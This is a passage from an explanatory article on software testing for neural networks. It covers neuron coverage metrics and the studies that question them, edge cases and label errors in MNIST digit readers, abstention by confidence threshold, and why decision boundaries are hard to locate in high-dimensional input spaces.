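The tool increases this total by gradient ascent. For each pixel, it calculates how much the total would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. It then adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the total and repeats the calculation on the new image. Training a network uses a similar calculation but changes the weights instead of the image.

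Unrestricted changes could produce unrealistic images, so the tool can only brighten or darken the whole image, change a single small rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. When the chosen network disagrees with the others, the tool saves the image as a test and moves on to the next seed.

The test oracle is disagreement between networks. If two networks classify an image as a 5 and a third classifies it as a 3, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester can tell without knowing the label. Pei and colleagues used the majority's answer as the label when they retrained networks on these images. The method misses any error that all the networks share, and it works poorly on networks that are too similar. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by a single image, the tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

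Pei and colleagues found that DeepXplore's images covered, on average, 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly chosen test inputs and 33.2% more than the same number of adversarial inputs.

The coverage term may have contributed little to this. In three experiments on MNIST, Pei and colleagues ran the tool with λ₂ = 0, which removes the term, and with λ₂ = 1. Including the term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, for example from 69.4% to 70.6%, and the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. The images' average distance from the seed images rose by 7% to 30%, which Pei and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. But the tool could only brighten or darken whole images in these experiments, so a greater distance mainly reflects a larger change in brightness and does not show that the tool found more kinds of error.

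### Too coarse or too fine

Neuron coverage with a low threshold easily reaches 100%. DeepXplore reached it on all 15 networks that Pei and colleagues tested, starting from 6 to 35 seed images per task. For the digit-recognition networks, it needed nine seeds and about seven seconds. Sun and colleagues likewise note that a few training images can be enough. Once coverage is at 100%, a tester cannot use it to choose which image to add next or to distinguish a suite of 30 images from one of 10,000.

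For the image and driving networks, this 100% excludes the fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Pei and colleagues left these layers out because some of their neurons were very hard to activate. The 256 neurons of the digit reader in the previous section form such a layer.

A higher threshold or more bins makes the measure harder to satisfy. The table gives scores for LeNet-1 on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The neuron coverage scores come from Usman and colleagues, and the *k*-multisection scores come from Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*. The two papers appear to describe the same trained network, since their scores agree wherever their settings overlap.

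| Neuron coverage | | *K*-multisection coverage | |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0 | 100% | *k* = 10 | 95.0% |
| *t* = 0.2 | 61.9% | *k* = 100 | 82.7% |
| *t* = 0.5 | 31.0% | *k* = 1,000 | 60.2% |
| *t* = 0.75 | 23.8% | *k* = 10,000 | 35.4% |

Raising the threshold lowers the ceiling on coverage. Li and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.9, and coverage stayed at 23.8%. The tester cannot tell from this figure whether the other neurons need better tests or whether no readable digit would ever activate them that strongly.

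With many bins, filling them all takes a very large number of images. LeNet-5's 268 neurons have 2.68 million bins at *k* = 10,000, and one image fills at most 268 of them. If a neuron's outputs were spread evenly at random over its range, 10,000 images would hit about 63% of its bins, and hitting every bin would take about 98,000 images on average. Real outputs cluster, so they fill the bins more slowly. Ma and colleagues measured coverage between 37% and 40% for the three LeNets with the full test set. Doubling the suite with adversarial images raised this to at most 52.3%.

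Another measure from *DeepGauge* records which *k* neurons in each layer have the highest outputs and counts the different patterns. The 10,000 MNIST test images produced only 76 patterns in LeNet-1 with *k* = 1, but 9,684 in LeNet-5 with *k* = 3, where nearly every image had its own. In ResNet-50, a network for photographs with about 94,000 neurons, 5,000 pictures produced 4,999 patterns even with *k* = 1. Almost any new picture would then raise the count, as with full activation patterns.

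According to Xie and colleagues, coarse measures miss some of the ways a network has learned to reach a decision, while fine ones require huge numbers of inputs, many of which lead to very similar decisions. Testers have little basis for choosing a setting between these extremes. Yuan and colleagues found that the scores of earlier measures are usually very sensitive to such settings, and that the papers proposing those measures give hardly any guidance on them. Nothing in a neuron's range of outputs indicates whether it should be divided into 10 bins or 10,000, whereas a branch in ordinary code has two outcomes because the programmer wrote a condition that can be true or false.

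## Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

A tester might raise neuron coverage to find more faults, to help the network make fewer mistakes after retraining, or to get a more varied set of tests. The evidence on whether this works is different for each goal.

Ma and colleagues supported their coverage measures by adding adversarial images to the MNIST test set and showing that coverage rose. But this doubled the size of the test set, and coverage tends to rise as a test set grows, whatever the new images contain. A fair comparison would measure the rise from adding the same number of non-adversarial images.

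Coverage measures divide the possible neuron outputs into many small cells, such as the bins of *k*-multisection coverage. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and co-workers found adversarial examples spread throughout these cells, while natural images were sparse. If that is generally true, a tool that searches for adversarial examples will find some in whichever cells it visits, so its success is not evidence that covering more cells helps.

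### Generating tests for coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined how a test suite changes when a tool tries to raise its neuron coverage. They started with two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which change pixels slightly to push the network towards a wrong answer. To both methods they added a term that rewards images for which all the neurons in a layer have similar outputs, so that otherwise inactive neurons activate.

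They varied the weight of this term to produce 2,095 suites of 100 images each. They tested eight networks, which read digits, classified photographs or steered a car. They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of the suites, with 64 results for each property. They counted a correlation of 0.7 or higher as strong.

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
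|---|---|---|
| Share of images the network got wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural appearance | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of the network's answers over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

They measured natural appearance with two automatic scores that other researchers had developed for judging computer-generated pictures, and left out the digits because the scores are unsuitable for them. The answers became less evenly spread across classes because images of some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed images towards those classes.

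The results also varied unpredictably between networks. Both strong correlations with wrong answers, 0.76 and 0.75, came from a digit reader with ten hidden layers. The same settings gave −0.23 and −0.18 for a similar digit reader with five hidden layers. A cut-off of 0.7 is strict, though. Five of the eight correlations for ResNet-56, a photograph classifier, were between 0.5 and 0.6, and Harel-Canada and colleagues did not count them as support.

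Some of the harm probably came from the way Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage. Giving more weight to activating neurons in the calculation leaves less for causing an error. On average, 65% of the images fooled the network when the coverage term had no weight, and 35% did when it had the most. Pei and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off in DeepXplore, which found fewer disagreements between networks when they included a coverage term. Both experiments are evidence against generating tests to maximise neuron coverage. They are weaker evidence about a suite whose coverage is high because somebody collected varied images, and Harel-Canada and colleagues do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

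### Errors compared with harmless noise

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made the comparison missing from the early work. They tested transformers, the type of network behind language models like ChatGPT, on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They treated the outputs of each layer's main components as neurons and averaged each output over all the words or word fragments in a text.

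They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it got wrong. In one pair of questions, misspelling "How" as "Htow" had no effect on the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" flipped it. They then added either the 5,000 harmless texts or the 5,000 error-causing texts to the originals and measured how much coverage rose.

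The average difference was largest for models of the same type as GPT-2 and Llama. The table shows their rise in coverage in percentage points.

| Measure | Setting | Harmless texts added | Error-causing texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | *t* = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| *K*-multisection coverage | *k* = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | none | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | none | 21.8 | 22.6 |

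Across all models and measures, the error-causing texts raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than the harmless ones did. (One passage of the paper gives 0.28.) The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage had room to rise, but it is too small to be useful. A tester who sees boundary coverage rise by 22 points cannot tell whether all 5,000 new texts cause errors or none do.

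This result has limits. Averaging over a whole text may dilute the effect of a single misspelled word. Ren and colleagues left out the intermediate values with which a transformer relates words to each other, and suggest that future measures include them. They also skipped several measures because of their computing or technical requirements, including Sun and colleagues' pairs of neurons and Xie and colleagues' decision paths. The models date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest has 7 billion weights and biases. Ren and colleagues found similar trends from 110 million up to that size, but these may not continue in the much larger models of 2026.

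Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for errors. A program made 10,000 new texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided versions, the program put texts that raised coverage back in the queue for further changes.

| Guidance | Error-causing texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
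| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Guidance by neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors than no guidance, while all three measures together found 456 more, an increase of 4.56 percentage points, or 29%. The counts support the 4.56% given in the abstract, not the 3.35% in the introduction. In translation and summarisation, guidance by all three measures lowered the quality of the models' output by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for unguided changes, but took more than two hours of extra computing.

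This is the best result for coverage as a way to find faults, but coverage may not explain all of the gain. The guided program could alter the same text several times, while the unguided one apparently altered only the original texts. A model is more likely to make a mistake on a text with several changes than on one with a single change. Using all three measures also sends more texts back for further changes, since a rise in any of them is enough. Comparing the guided program with one that put texts back at random, equally often, would show how much of the gain came from coverage.

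Nearly all of these studies use adversarial examples as the faults to find. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly tested coverage on other faults, such as ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong or bugs in its training code.

### Robustness after retraining

Developers usually retrain a network on the tests it failed, so several studies examined whether tests with higher coverage produce a more robust network. A network is robust if small changes to the input do not easily alter its answers.

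In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used three methods to make adversarial examples for each network and retrained it separately on each of the three sets, for 100 networks in total. For every network they calculated eight coverage measures and two robustness scores. One score, CLEVER, estimates the smallest change to an input that would alter the network's answer, which is the distance from that input to the nearest decision boundary.

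They then used Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often, across all pairs of networks, the one with higher coverage is also more robust. The result is 1 if it always is and −1 if it never is. Dong and colleagues found only a limited correlation and concluded that improving coverage does not help improve robustness.

Coverage depends on the network as well as the tests, as the scores of the LeNet networks showed, so comparing different networks this way is difficult. A low correlation across networks could partly reflect differences in their design.

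*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compares training sets with different levels of coverage. Yan and colleagues used eight networks and three datasets. They generated images with coverage-guided tools such as DeepHunter, which alters images, for example by blurring, rotating or brightening them, and uses coverage to decide which ones to alter further. They then retrained the networks on these images and measured their accuracy on adversarial examples. Accuracy did not rise steadily as coverage rose.

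Retraining did help against the type of image used for it. Networks retrained on DeepHunter's images resisted similar images, but not adversarial examples from gradient-based methods, which calculate how each pixel affects the network's error. The reverse was true of networks trained on gradient-based examples. The coverage-guided images contained larger changes that people could easily see. Yan and colleagues compare using them to testing a program with inputs that its specification rules out, where a failure may not be a fault.

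Yan and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where they consider it largely proven that more coverage leads to more bugs found and fixed. The studies of Java programs conflict, so they do not support such a strong claim. The gap between neural networks and ordinary code may therefore be smaller than their paper suggests.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work with nine networks and four datasets, including higher-resolution satellite images. They confirmed that quality does not rise steadily with coverage and that gradient-based methods find more failures than coverage-guided ones.

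In a more direct test of coverage, they divided the generated images into those that raised coverage and those that did not, and retrained networks on each group. The two groups of retrained networks did not differ significantly in quality. Both sets of images came from the same kind of tool, so the differences between DeepHunter and gradient-based methods cannot explain the result.

One finding favours the coverage-guided tools. Retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the failures that DeepHunter had found. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to DeepHunter's rotations and blurring, which gradient-based methods cannot perform. But when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to changes that gradient-based methods can make, such as small shifts in pixel values, retraining still did not repair the failures. A developer could therefore use both types of tool, although it is unclear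 whether DeepHunter finds its distinctive failures because of coverage or because of how it alters images.

These studies do not show whether coverage helps to find faults, because a test suite could expose many failures that retraining then does not fix.

### Ranking test suites by diversity

Neuron coverage is much better at telling a varied test suite from a repetitive one. Ren and colleagues measured coverage for a suite of 5,000 different texts, a suite of the same size made up of a few texts and many slightly altered copies of them, and a larger suite of such copies. They expected the different texts to have the highest coverage and the smaller suite of copies the lowest. With Llama, boundary coverage followed that order, at 45.0% for the different texts, 36.2% for the larger suite of copies and 26.3% for the smaller one.

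Coverage gave the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of model, measure and setting for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. (The paper's text gives the total as 44 of 56, but its tables add up to 44 of 55.) Of the seven failures in classification, three involved neuron coverage with a low threshold, where almost any suite covers nearly every neuron, and three involved NLC, the measure based on how neurons vary together. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage always gave the expected order.

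Ren and colleagues got an even clearer result for class balance when they compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split equally between two classes. With Llama, doubling the number of texts within the class raised boundary coverage only from 31.3% to 32.7%, while splitting the 5,000 texts between two classes raised it to 45.0%. Coverage increased in this order, as expected, in 30 of 33 cases.

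Yuan and colleagues introduced the first of these designs and used it on photographs to show that NLC was better than earlier measures. Kim and colleagues object that comparing the diversity of test suites requires choosing a way to measure it. For example, noisy copies of one photograph look the same to a person but may produce different outputs inside a network.

Kim and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 by comparing how often neuron outputs of different sizes occurred in the full test set and in suites of noisy copies. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images matched the full test set closely. For copies of 100 images that the network processes in a similar way, the difference from the full test set was about 200 times as large. A repetitive suite can therefore resemble a varied one if its starting images are well chosen. However, they compared averages over each suite, and an average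 can stay the same when unusual images are removed. Their result shows that the ranking is open to dispute, but not that 100 images are as varied as 10,000.

### The dispute over NLC

Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to avoid arbitrary thresholds and bins. Kim and colleagues argue that, as a result, NLC lacks the basic properties of a coverage measure. A coverage score should never fall when a tester adds a test, should not depend on the order in which the tests run, and should have a known maximum so that the tester can set a target.

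Their example uses one neuron, for which NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite still contains the original two.

Yuan and colleagues address this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tester runs 10 and −10 first, the program ignores the other two tests and the score is 100. If the tester runs 5 and −5 first, the other two tests raise the variance from 25 to 62.5, so the program keeps all four and the score is 62.5.

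To measure how much this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of six combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. A tester comparing two suites could easily mistake a gap of this size for a real difference between them.

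The sum over layers is also misleading. In every case Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the score, so the score reflected little of the rest of the network. They recommend reporting each layer separately, much as coverage tools for ordinary code report each file.

For each layer, they propose replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance table, which reflects the volume over which the neuron outputs spread. Unlike the sum, the determinant can distinguish between layers in which different neurons vary together. They acknowledge that this change would not solve the main problems. Another weakness is that the determinant is zero if any neuron gives the same output for every test, or if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests.

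Ren and colleagues saw the effects of these problems in language models. The original NLC score fell every time they added error-causing texts, while the version that ignores some tests rose in some cases and fell in others. Kim and colleagues still think NLC could be useful for guiding a program that generates tests, and they accept that Yuan and colleagues' experiment on that use was properly designed. They object to using NLC to measure how complete a test suite is.

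### Why a varied suite can miss faults

Higher coverage does not always find more faults, even in the two-neuron network from the discussion of code paths. The network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, and its output is wrong only when *x* is above 0.9. The first neuron's output ranges from 0 to 0.7 and the second's from 0 to 0.3. *k*-multisection coverage with *k* = 2 splits each range in half, which gives four bins to cover.

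| Test inputs | Bins covered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.88 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

The first suite is varied and has full coverage but finds no faults. The second has three similar inputs and half the coverage, but every test fails. Coverage increases when tests are far apart, whereas finding this fault depends on testing one particular region. The inputs 0.88 and 0.92 fall into the same bins, although the decision boundary at 0.9 lies between them.

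More bins would separate those two inputs, but coverage would still not show which bins contain wrong answers, because it is calculated from neuron outputs without the correct labels. Coverage in ordinary code is also measured without checking the answers, but a new path through the code has a fair chance of exposing a new fault. Ren and colleagues' results with misspelled texts suggest that new neuron outputs are a much weaker sign of a fault, since harmless changes produce nearly as many new outputs as harmful ones.

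Kim and colleagues similarly argue that suites of edge cases can find many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. They made 101 faulty versions of networks for CIFAR-10 and counted how many each test suite detected. The ordinary test images detected 44, and slightly altered versions of them, which didn't change the original network's answers, detected 46. The difference is too small to show that altered images make a stronger suite, but Kim and colleagues expect them to be useful because the changes move the images closer to the decision boundary. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such images make a weaker suite.

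Variety is still useful, because a suite that contains only 5s cannot show how a network classifies 7s. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose which texts to label when the budget covers only some of them. Coverage suits this task because it does not require labels. MNIST images are already labeled, so a tester can check a suite's balance more simply by counting the images of each digit.

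## What is an edge case for a program that reads handwritten digits?

In ordinary code, a tester finds edge cases by looking up the limits in the specification. A digit reader also has such limits, because a pixel's brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Boundary value analysis would test each pixel at 0, 1, 254, 255 and an ordinary value such as 100. Testing every combination of five values per input took only 25 tests for the Java adding method, but would take 5^784, or about 10^548, for 784 pixels.

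A version that needs fewer images varies one pixel at a time. The tester starts from an ordinary image and sets each pixel in turn to the four extreme values, which takes 4 × 784 + 1 = 3,137 images, including the original. If every pixel of the starting image is at 100, the tests are all grey squares with at most one odd dot. If the starting image is a 5, they all show the same 5 with at most one odd dot, and some are duplicates because many pixels are already black. These tests cover the extremes of pixel brightness but don't show how much a 5 can change before it stops being a 5.

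Many pixels have to change together to turn one digit into another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. There are more than 10^39 ways to choose 20 of the image's 784 pixels, and hardly any of them produce a 5.

Herbold and Haar (2020), in *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning*, reject the one-at-a-time method for machine learning because it ignores how inputs interact, and add that it is unclear where the valid inputs end. Extreme numbers are still useful for testing the code around a model. They fed such data to three machine learning libraries and found eleven previously unknown bugs, most of them with values close to the largest a computer can represent. They were looking for crashes, though, which a tester can recognise without knowing the right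 answer.

### The decision boundary and the intended boundary

A digit reader's specification is little more than "output the digit that the image shows". People largely agree on which digit that is. When Tramèr and colleagues showed 100 ordinary MNIST test images to human evaluators, all the evaluators gave the same answer for 98 of them, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. Yet nobody can state the rule people use to recognize a digit. For example, "a 6 has a closed loop at the bottom" fails for any 6 whose writer stopped before closing the loop.

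The network's decision boundary isn't written down anywhere, but a program can find points on it by running the network on many inputs. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) proposes this kind of search for any software with an incomplete or missing specification. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) applies the idea to classifiers. The search finds where the network's answer changes, but only people can judge whether it should change there.

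A fault is a valid input that lies between the two boundaries, like age 18 in the faulty ticket function. A digit reader might be given a 5 whose lower curve bends towards the stroke above it, leaving a gap. As the gap closes, the 5 becomes a 6. The figures below are invented.

| Gap in pixels | People's answer | Network's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 5 | correct |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | fault |
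| 4 | 5 | 6 | fault |
| 3 | some say 5, some say 6 | 6 | no single right answer |
| 2 | some say 5, some say 6 | 6 | no single right answer |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | correct |

Unlike the age limit of 18, the intended boundary between digits is a range of images that could reasonably be read as more than one digit. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero of being correct. Whether an image is truly ambiguous depends on the task, not the network. A good network's decision boundary should stay within the ambiguous images, because wherever it leaves them, the network misclassifies clear ones. Weiss and colleagues argue that adding these misclassified images to the training data will improve the network, but adding ambiguous ones may not.

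A change to an image can also cross people's boundary between two digits without crossing the network's. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program to look for such cases. For each test image, it found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied only some of the differing pixels into the test image. For 55 of 100 images, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new digit. The successful changes affected about 26 pixels on average.

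An ordinary network gave the new answer for 80% of images that had been altered so that people saw a different digit. Five networks designed to resist small changes did so for only 27% to 58% of the images. Their designers had assumed that a small change never alters the right answer. A mathematical proof guaranteed that another network would keep its correct answer on 87% of test images if each pixel changed by no more than 40% of the brightness range. Tramèr and colleagues altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network agreed with people on only 12% of them.

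### Kinds of edge case

Among the inputs that are difficult for a digit reader, shapes partway between two digits are the most like edge cases in ordinary code. A 5 can look like a 6 if its bottom closes or a 9 if its top closes, and a leaning 1 with a long upper stroke can look like a 7.

| Kind of input | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Between two digits | a 5 that has almost closed into a 6 | 5, 6 or either |
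| Rare style | a 7 with a bar through its stem | 7 |
| Unusual strokes or position | a 2 that touches the edge of the image | 2 |
| Wrong label | a clear 4 with the label 9 | 4, though the test expects 9 |
| No digit | a letter or a shoe | none of the ten |

People who are used to crossed 7s recognize them easily, so a crossed 7 is an edge case only if the cross changes the network's answer, for example because few writers in the training data crossed their 7s. The same is true of thick, faint and shifted strokes, as long as people can still read the digit. A 5 too faint for anyone to read is outside the validity domain, the set of inputs that the system is required to handle.

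A hobbyist's 2015 blog post, *My artificial neural networks are not human*, gives an example of a digit in an unusual position. The author trained a network that read about 98% of the MNIST test images correctly, then used a mouse to draw a 2 that reached the edge of the image. The network classified it as a 5 with more than 99.9% confidence, but it read a smaller 2 correctly. The author suspected that the large 2 failed because most MNIST digits have an empty border around them. That is plausible, but the smaller 2 was also in a different style, so size may not explain the different results.

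Wrong labels are faults in the test oracle, not in the network, but they look the same in a test report. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, counted them for MNIST. They used a network's predictions to pick out the 100 test images whose labels looked most doubtful and showed each one to five people. For 15 images, fewer than three of the five agreed with the label:

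- for ten, a majority chose the digit that the network had suggested
- for three, a majority saw neither that digit nor the one on the label
- for two, there was no majority

Fifteen of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, or 0.15%, are known to have wrong labels. The true number may be higher, since nobody checked 9,900 of the images. *Confident Learning* (2019) found wrong labels in the training images too, although most researchers had assumed MNIST was free of errors.

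Even fifteen images matter, because good networks make few mistakes on MNIST. A network with an error rate of 0.51% is marked wrong on 51 of the 10,000 test images. If it gave the right digit for all ten images with a correctable label, about a fifth of those 51 errors would be due to wrong labels.

### Digits that people read differently

Correcting the label of an ambiguous digit does not help, because no single label is right. MNIST contains few such images. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 test images that a network was least certain about and looked for digits that a person might read in two ways. They picked out 18, only a few of which they considered clearly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were not valid digits, and others were clear to a person. A network's uncertainty therefore does not reliably show whether people would disagree about a digit.

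Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, measured this on a larger scale. They had 246 people read nearly 20,000 images generated near the decision boundaries of networks, and people disagreed about more than half of them. For one network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after the network was trained further on people's answers. The first correlation may be low partly because the network's uncertainty varies less among images chosen to lie near a boundary.

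People seem to disagree partly because they place the boundary between two digits in slightly different places. When Wei and colleagues trained a network further on one person's answers, it predicted that person's choices about 5 percentage points better than a network trained on the whole group's answers.

A tester can leave out an ambiguous digit, accept either answer, or label it with probabilities, such as "half 3, half 8", and check whether the network divides its confidence the same way. Weiss and colleagues used probabilities for digits they generated halfway between two classes, and checked whether a network's two most likely answers were the intended pair. Networks trained only on ordinary MNIST images gave the intended pair for 32% of the digits, and networks also trained on ambiguous digits did so for 95%. However, a program assigned the labels, and Weiss and colleagues checked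 only a sample of 300 by eye.

### Letting the network answer "I don't know"

Many developers would prefer a network that declines to answer when it is unsure. The usual way is to turn its ten scores into confidences that add up to 1. For scores *s*₀ to *s*₉, the confidence in digit *k* is

e^*s*ₖ / (e^*s*₀ + … + e^*s*₉).

The program then outputs "I don't know" if the highest confidence is below a threshold such as 90%. When only two digits are plausible, a tie gives each 50%, and one reaches 90% when its score is about 2.2 higher than the other's.

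The program thus refuses images in a strip along the network's own decision boundary. In the invented example, this strip might contain the images with gaps of 5 and 6 pixels, while people are unsure about gaps of 2 and 3. Refusing these images would prevent the fault at 5 but not necessarily the one at 4, and it would withhold a correct answer at 6.

Weiss and colleagues compared 16 methods for detecting doubtful images. They trained networks on both ordinary and ambiguous digits, then tested the methods on ambiguous digits, adversarial examples, corrupted digits and pictures of clothes. A method's score is the probability that it rates a random doubtful image as more doubtful than a random ordinary digit. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

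| Method | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Average confidence of 20 networks | 0.97 | not tested | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Surprise (the ratio *a*/*b*) | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and a poor copy suggests that the image is unlike the training data. Like the surprise ratio, this method detects unfamiliar images but is little or no use for ambiguous ones. The ambiguous images were familiar here because the networks had trained on similar ones. Confidence works well for ambiguous digits and less well for the rest, so Weiss and colleagues recommend combining several methods. The 0.79 for adversarial examples also depends on the attack. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves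 the confidence low, but a stronger one can push the confidence in the wrong digit close to 100%.

### High confidence in meaningless images

The main objection to relying on confidence is that it can be high for images that show no digit. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this is unavoidable for ReLU networks if inputs can be arbitrarily large. If all the pixel values are multiplied by a larger and larger number, the ReLUs eventually stop switching on or off, and each score then changes linearly. The gap between the fastest-rising score and the others keeps growing, so the network's confidence in that digit approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every starting image, provided that no two scores depend on the pixels in exactly the same way.

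Real pixels cannot exceed 255, so the proof does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested a digit reader on random noise. Multiplying the pixel values by about 1.5 typically raised the program's confidence to 99.9%. When they cut the values back to the permitted range, the confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% of the noise images.

They also tried to fix the problem by changing the training. Half of the images in each training step were noise, and the network was trained to give all ten digits equal confidence on them. For each noise image, the training program searched for a nearby version that the network classified with higher confidence, and used that instead. The table compares this network with one trained normally. "Accepted" is the share of images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of real digits.

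| Images | Ordinary training: average confidence | Accepted | Noise training: average confidence | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.1% | 95% | 98.6% | 95% |
| Letters | 82.1% | 37.4% | 75.2% | 31.3% |
| Clothes | 65.4% | 12.1% | 23.9% | 0.3% |
| Noise | 46.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 100% | 16.2% | 4.2% |

Training on noise nearly solved the problem for noise and clothes but made little difference for letters. The network should accept some letters, since a handwritten O can look exactly like a 0. But letters are the images most similar to digits, so they lie close to the edge of the validity domain, where a tester most needs the network to reject images correctly. Adding an eleventh class for "not a digit" would have the same problem, because the developer has to choose examples of non-digits and the network may not generalise to other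 kinds.

A single "I don't know" also covers situations that call for different responses. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the patient has an implant that is rare in the training data, a doctor should read the image, and developers can then add it to the training set. If the image does not contain enough information for anyone to decide, the system should report probabilities. If the input is not an ultrasound image, the system should refuse to predict.

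The threshold in the table also rejects 5% of real digits, about 500 of the 10,000 test images, although the ordinary network gets only 51 of the 10,000 wrong. A network that refused every image would make no mistakes, so testers need to report the share of valid digits a network refuses alongside its error rate on the rest.

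## Why is a decision boundary hard to locate among hundreds of input dimensions?

To test a network on both sides of its decision boundary, a tester first has to find the boundary. In the ticket function, it is a single point on the line of ages. If the price depended on two numbers, such as age and income, the boundary would be a curve, and with three numbers it would be a surface. A boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space because requiring two scores to tie removes one degree of freedom. The digit reader takes 784 pixels as input, so its boundary has 783 dimensions.

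A tester can find an age limit between 0 and 127 with seven tests by halving the range each time. The same method works along a line of images that runs from the digit 5 to the digit 6, but it finds only one point on the boundary surface.

Mapping the whole decision boundary would take a grid of test images. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, point out that a grid with 100 values per axis has 10,000 points for two inputs and 100^*n* for *n* inputs. Even if each pixel can only be black or white, the grid for a 784-pixel image has 2^784 points, or about 10^236.

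That grid would still be very coarse. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences, an image that is mid-grey throughout is 14 away from every point on the grid. By comparison, changing 26 pixels, the average number Tramèr and colleagues needed to turn one digit into another, moves an image by at most 5.1.

Testing random images is also a poor way to find the boundary. Two images with random pixels are nearly always between 10.7 and 12.2 apart, so a new one is hardly ever close to an earlier one, let alone to a digit. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) note in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* that even with 100 dimensions, random inputs are extremely unlikely to resemble real ones. Starting from a real digit solves that problem, but the tester then has to choose among a huge number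 of directions in which to change it.

### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

Suppose the boundary near an image of a 5 is flat and lies at distance *r*. A tester adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. However many pixels there are, that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation *σ*. The chance of crossing is therefore

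Φ(−*r*/*σ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *x*. The table uses *σ* = 0.1 and ignores the limits on pixel brightness.

| Distance to the boundary | Noisy copies needed for one crossing, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 741 |
| 0.4 | 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 million |
| 0.6 | 1 billion |

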